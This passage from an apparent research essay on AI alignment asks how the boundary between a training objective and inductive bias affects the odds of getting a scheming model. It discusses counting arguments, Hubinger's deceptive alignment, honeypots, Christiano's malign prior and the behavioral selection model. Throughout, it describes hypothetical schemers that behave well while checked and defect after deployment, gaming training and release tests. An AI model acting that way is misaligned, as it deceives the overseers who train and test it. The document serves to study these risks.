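| The whole design | Probably not | Specification, perhaps unforeseen | The architecture, optimizer and earlier training too |
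| The full selection criterion | Only if training is equally likely to produce either | Specification, or bad luck | Nothing more directly, but they can train again and compare the results |

The tie in the first row assumes that "reward" means the scores the model actually received. Some people in online discussions of alignment use a wider meaning, in which a model maximizes the reward only if it would do so in every situation it could face, including those that never come up in training. Under that meaning, a schemer that seizes power after deployment would not maximize the reward, provided the reward process would score a takeover badly, so there would be no tie. But only scores given in training can change the weights, so they are the only rewards we need to predict which model training will produce.

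If the objective is the whole loss, whether the saint and the schemer tie depends on which terms the designers included. A penalty on description length favours whichever model has the shorter goal, and a penalty on reasoning steps favours the saint. An exact tie is even less likely if the objective is the whole training design, because many settings could slightly favour one of the two models.

### The same run under four labels

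Moving the line between the objective and inductive bias doesn't change the chance of getting a schemer. Suppose $s$ is all the settings of a training run, including the data, rewards, penalties, architecture and optimizer. The run produces each model $m$ with some probability $P(m \mid s)$. Drawing the line sorts the settings into "objective" and "inductive bias", but the probability doesn't depend on how we sort them.

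Suppose training can produce only two models, a saint and a schemer, and each part of the run multiplies the schemer's odds by some power of 2. To use invented numbers, the rewards contribute 0 bits, the penalties −1 (slightly favouring the saint), the other design choices 4, and everything else 2. The total is 5 bits, so the odds of a schemer are $2^5 = 32$ to 1, a probability of about 97%.

| The objective is | Bits from the objective | Bits from everything else | Total | Winner on the objective alone |
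|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward alone | 0 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| The whole loss | −1 | 6 | 5 | Saint |
| The whole design | 3 | 2 | 5 | Schemer |
| The full selection criterion | 5 | 0 | 5 | Schemer |

The last column shows how a choice of words can mislead us. Many arguments start by assuming that the model does as well as possible on the objective. If the objective is the whole loss, then under this assumption the model is certain to be a saint, even though the actual run produces a schemer 97% of the time. If the objective is the whole design, the model is certain to be a schemer. Where we draw the boundary doesn't change the real probability, but it changes the result we get when we assume that training perfectly optimizes the part of the criterion we call the objective and ignore the rest.

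Relabelling a preference is different from writing it into the loss. Suppose the 4 bits from the design come from a preference for simple models. Calling that preference part of the objective leaves the odds at 32 to 1. But if a designer adds a penalty of the same strength to the loss, the preference counts twice, and the odds rise to $2^9 = 512$ to 1. Where a term sits in the code can also matter. With Adam, for example, adding an L2 penalty to the loss is not equivalent to decaying the weights directly.

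### Whose mistake a schemer is

*Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes sorting alignment failures by their cause. A failure is outer if the model misbehaves mainly because its training rewards were wrong, and inner if the main cause was inductive bias. This treats the objective as ending at the reward, so a schemer that received correct rewards counts as an inner failure.

People don't apply such labels consistently, though. An alignment researcher described two scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first, an AI writes changes to a codebase and human programmers reward the useful ones, judging every change correctly throughout training. After deployment, the AI builds farms where it forces people to spend all day approving useless changes. The second scenario adds that the AI wrote useful code in training only to trick the programmers. Most called the first an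 outer failure, and almost all called the second an inner failure. But since the second only adds detail to the first, the first can't clearly be an outer failure if the second is clearly an inner one.

The answer also depends on what counts as good feedback. If it means rewarding good code, the programmers gave good feedback, and the failure is in what the AI learned from it. If it means rewarding good code written *for good reasons*, the programmers in the second scenario gave bad feedback every time, because they were rewarding an AI that was deceiving them. Designers can't give feedback that meets this standard by looking only at the code.

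*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* traces the disagreement to different ideas of what the reward function is responsible for. With a general AI, it seems natural to expect the reward function to rule out kidnapping, but with a narrow one, we feel we shouldn't need to mention it, because the system should learn its limited task anyway. The paper suggests stating in advance which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process.

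That makes the labels consistent, but it doesn't determine who is to blame. In the emergent misalignment experiments, before the researchers added the KL term, the preference for general malice was a bias under the first two boundaries and part of the specification under the last two. Wherever we draw the boundary, we could reasonably hold the researchers responsible for that preference only once they knew about it. A designer who knows that a setting favours schemers and leaves it unchanged can't avoid blame just because the setting isn't in the loss.

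### Remedies at each boundary

A designer who thinks of the objective as the reward alone will try to fix a schemer with better scoring and more varied tasks. These changes can separate a schemer from a saint only if the two behave differently on the new tasks. Hubinger suggests honeypots, situations designed to look like a real chance to defect. He expects them to catch some early deceptive models, which researchers should then study. He doesn't expect retraining on those examples to work, because SGD can either remove the deception or make the model better at hiding it. He guesses that SGD would do the latter, since making the model more cautious about when to defect is a much smaller change than giving it a new goal.

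He concludes that the pressure against deception must come from something other than behaviour. One reason is that a schemer scores equally well whatever its goal, so on his account, once a model is scheming, the updates that improve performance no longer affect its goal. Only "regularization updates", which come from a preference about the weights themselves, still affect it.

Weight penalties are unusual because a schemer can't escape them by behaving well. But they don't necessarily push the model towards honesty, since a strong simplicity penalty might just replace the schemer's goal with a simpler one that also leads to scheming. A designer who looks only at the loss could also miss some of this pressure, such as AdamW's weight decay.

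At the level of the whole design, the timing of an intervention can matter. Hubinger would use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, early in training, when the model has only rough stand-ins for the intended goal and no reason to hide them. Designers could then see which way the model is heading and correct it. He warns against simply adding today's tools to the loss, because gradient descent might find a model that satisfies them without becoming honest. He thinks designers will probably need to train on such tools eventually, but should do so only once they understand why gradient descent makes each change.

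So a measurement can be useful for guiding training from outside but become unreliable once it is part of the loss. A designer who has found a good way to detect schemers can't assume it belongs in the objective.

### What a model can game

There is a natural reason to put the line at the reward. Suppose the designers use a penalty on the squares of the weights, so that training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_w}\left[r(x)\right] - \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

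where $\pi_w$ is the model with weights $w$ and $x$ is something it writes. The model can raise the first term by writing something that scores better. It can't directly change the second, because the penalty depends only on the weights. Its behaviour does affect the updates, and so the weights it will have later, but steering those updates on purpose would take far more skill than writing a good answer. Training-gaming means aiming at reward, and it would be odd to say that a model games a penalty it has no way to influence.

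The reason works for weight penalties but fails for some other terms in the loss, such as a KL penalty, which a model can reduce by writing more like the pretrained model it started from. Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1 but had a probability of only 1% before reinforcement learning, and another earns 0.9 but had a probability of 50%. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.5$, the best solution makes the second answer about 41 times as likely as the first. A model that wants only reward would always give the first answer, while a model that understands the whole loss and wants to do well on it would usually give the second.

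Entropy bonuses, which reward a model for keeping its choices varied, also depend on what the model does. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* treats such a bonus as a prior too, one that gives every possible action the same probability. A model could therefore game a bonus that is also a prior in the Bayesian sense.

Some of the things a schemer most wants to influence aren't part of the loss. Developers test a model before releasing it, and they may retrain or discard it if they don't like the results. A schemer that wants power after deployment has to pass those tests as well as score well in training.

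| Part of the selection process | In the loss? | Can the model's behaviour affect it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | Yes |
| KL penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Squared-weight penalty | Yes | No |
| AdamW weight decay | No | No |
| Tests before release | No | Yes |
| Random initial weights | No | No |

For gaming, therefore, the distinction that matters is between what a model's behaviour can influence and what it can't. This is the same as the distinction between the reward and everything else only when the loss has no other terms that depend on outputs and nobody tests the model before release.

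This is a reason to define *training-gaming* by what a model can influence, and the definition would cover a schemer's behaviour better if it included release tests. But it is not a reason to leave other influences out of the explanation of how the schemer arose, because that explanation needs both the factors the model could affect and those it couldn't.

### A prior can be a mistake

The case for including inductive bias in what the designers are answerable for goes back at least to 2020, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the choice of prior is itself a safety problem. His argument concerns universal priors, which are broad enough to give some weight to every computable hypothesis. A prior $P$ is universal if for every other computable prior $Q$ there is a positive constant $c$ such that, for all data $x$,

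$$P(x) > c\,Q(x)$$

Any two universal priors lead to the same conclusions given enough data, but they can differ greatly when data is limited. Christiano thinks this difference allows a bad universal prior to contain a better one as one of its hypotheses.

His example is a programming language in which every character must be repeated ten times to have any useful effect. Suppose a good explanation of some data takes 1,000 characters in an ordinary language. In the repetitive language it takes 10,000. But if an interpreter for the ordinary language takes 200 characters before repetition (an invented figure), we can write the interpreter in 2,000 characters and add the explanation at its normal length, for 3,000 in total. A learner that prefers short programs will choose the version with the interpreter.

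Christiano expects something similar to happen with intelligent agents. An agent that can think about which worlds are likely has a better prior than a language that treats all programs of a given length alike. For example, it can rule out the many worlds in which nobody exists to ask the question. If such an agent takes far fewer bits to describe than its better prior saves, the simplest way to predict the data is to describe the agent and let it make the predictions.

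This could be dangerous in two ways. First, the network's prior might work better for agents with certain simple goals than for aligned agents, because agents with those simple goals never have to answer some of the hard questions people care about. Second, an agent with almost any goal might predict well while someone is checking, then do something catastrophic once nobody can check. The second danger combines the counting and simplicity arguments for scheming, since many goals lead to good predictions and some of them are easy to specify.

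Christiano thinks the mistake is using a prior that doesn't capture what we really believe, and he would prefer to fix the prior. The new prior would have to be good enough that no agent inside the system could predictably do better with its own. He is unsure how serious the problem is in practice but thinks there is a reasonable chance it will matter.

This lets us call a prior wrong, much as we can call a reward wrong, except that we judge the prior by what we believe instead of what we want. We can apply this standard to a saint and a schemer even if there is no fact about which goal is correct. A schemer's behaviour amounts to following the rule "give good answers while people can check, and do something else afterwards". Nobody believes that good answers follow this rule, so a prior that matched our beliefs would make it very improbable. But a network with a goal and a capable planner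 may never have to encode the rule itself, so a prior that favours short descriptions needn't count against such a network.

One objection is that a good prior can't be unsafe. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a former belief that the universal prior was simply reasoning well. On that view, if the prior gave serious weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation whose creators would interfere with its predictions, then we should too, and there would be no attack to worry about. The paper also describes a later shift toward taking Christiano's argument somewhat more seriously. The objection is strongest for someone who accepts the universal prior. Designers who use a neural network haven't accepted any such prior, since they chose the network because it works.

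Belrose and Pope's objection that neural networks look nothing like this idealized prediction still applies. Christiano thinks his points apply to networks too, but nobody has shown that a network's prior would favour a goal-directed agent over an ordinary predictor. His argument supports including the prior among the things designers need to get right, and would do so even if the prior favoured saints.

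### Where each side draws the line

In both of his frames, Carlsmith takes the training objective to end at the reward. When he treats simplicity as a contributor to reward, he mostly ignores factors beyond the reward, but when he treats it as an extra criterion, he lets those factors influence which model we get.

His strict counting argument also requires the models to be tied on every factor beyond that line. If we instead count only models that are equally likely to result from training, the step from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer" becomes valid, but nobody knows how to do that count. His hazy argument doesn't depend on where the boundary is, because a strong reason to expect a non-schemer could come from a penalty, the architecture or anything else that affects the outcome.

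When comparing finished models in his talk, Hubinger also treats the objective as ending at the reward, but his conclusion doesn't depend on this. If designers wrote the simplicity preference into the loss, the schemer would score better on the loss too, and we would call that a failure of specification. His idea of being some number of bits underwater also applies wherever the objective ends, because it measures how much the whole training process favours a deceptive model.

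His other argument, for training whose result depends on the path it takes, is harder to divide between the objective and inductive bias. Early in training, a model has only rough proxies for what the designers want, such as "go right" when the reward is for collecting a coin. Later it understands the training process better than its proxies reflect. SGD could then close the gap by making the proxies more accurate or by making the model aim for what it knows the designers want. Hubinger thinks it is easier to turn the existing proxies into long-term goals. The model then has a reason to use everything it knows to score well, and its reward rises at once.

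In this story, the finished schemer gets the same reward as a saint, but training made it a schemer because the change increased its reward. This can happen even if every individual reward is correct. A designer who looks for the cause only in simplicity or other biases would miss the role of reward. Under the causal test in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, it isn't clear how to classify the result, because the rewards caused the failure without being wrong.

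In their parody, Belrose and Pope count functions that fit the training data, so there the objective ends at data fit. Their positive case is about what SGD produces, so it concerns the full selection criterion and doesn't depend on where the objective ends. They also make the distinction between reward and data less sharp, because they see even REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, as a generalized form of imitation in which the model learns to copy attempts that scored better than expected and to avoid copying those that scored worse.

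How much of the favourable bias comes from the design still matters for their argument. If networks would generalize well under almost any recipe, we can expect the same from the next one. If they do so because engineers spent years adjusting the recipe, a change such as training on much longer tasks could weaken the bias. Where the objective ends doesn't affect the odds for a given run, but knowing which settings produced those odds helps us guess what will happen when developers change the settings.

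*Counting arguments in ai safety* considers even broader influences. It argues that our economic systems and the culture inside AI companies make it very likely that developers will select against an AI that wants to spend all its time building anime catgirls. These influences mostly work through the designers' choices, so we might count them as part of the whole design. Either way, counting only the goals that fit the training data would leave them out.

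Mallen and Shlegeris come closest to drawing the line that matters for gaming, since their behavioral selection model separates the effects of behaviour from implicit priors. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains the behavioural side with a causal graph whose nodes are possible consequences of the AI's actions. One such consequence is that a given "cognitive pattern", a piece of the AI's thinking that drives its choices, has influence through deployment. The question is which patterns lead to actions that make this outcome most likely.

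Tests before release count here even though they aren't in the loss, because they affect which patterns reach deployment. Reward matters as one step on the way to deployment. A pattern could aim at influence itself, at reward, or at something that comes before reward, such as pleasing the user, and do equally well if it leads to the same actions.

The result that all the fittest patterns behave alike assumes that only one way of behaving is best for being selected, as Mallen states in a footnote. If two kinds of answer were equally good for that, and saints tended to give one and schemers the other, selection would still not favour either motive. But designers could see the difference and start rewarding the kind saints give. A tie in fitness is therefore less of a problem than a tie in behaviour, because only a tie in behaviour leaves designers with no option but to change the priors.

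Mallen also says that the model leaves out some causes of motivation, including the AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the most important. He expects culture to shape AI motivations too, as it has shaped human ones, once the systems are stable enough. He adds that the motives of deployed systems may change, particularly if copies of a model can share memories and communicate. Even the full selection criterion would leave out such changes, because it covers only which model comes out of training.
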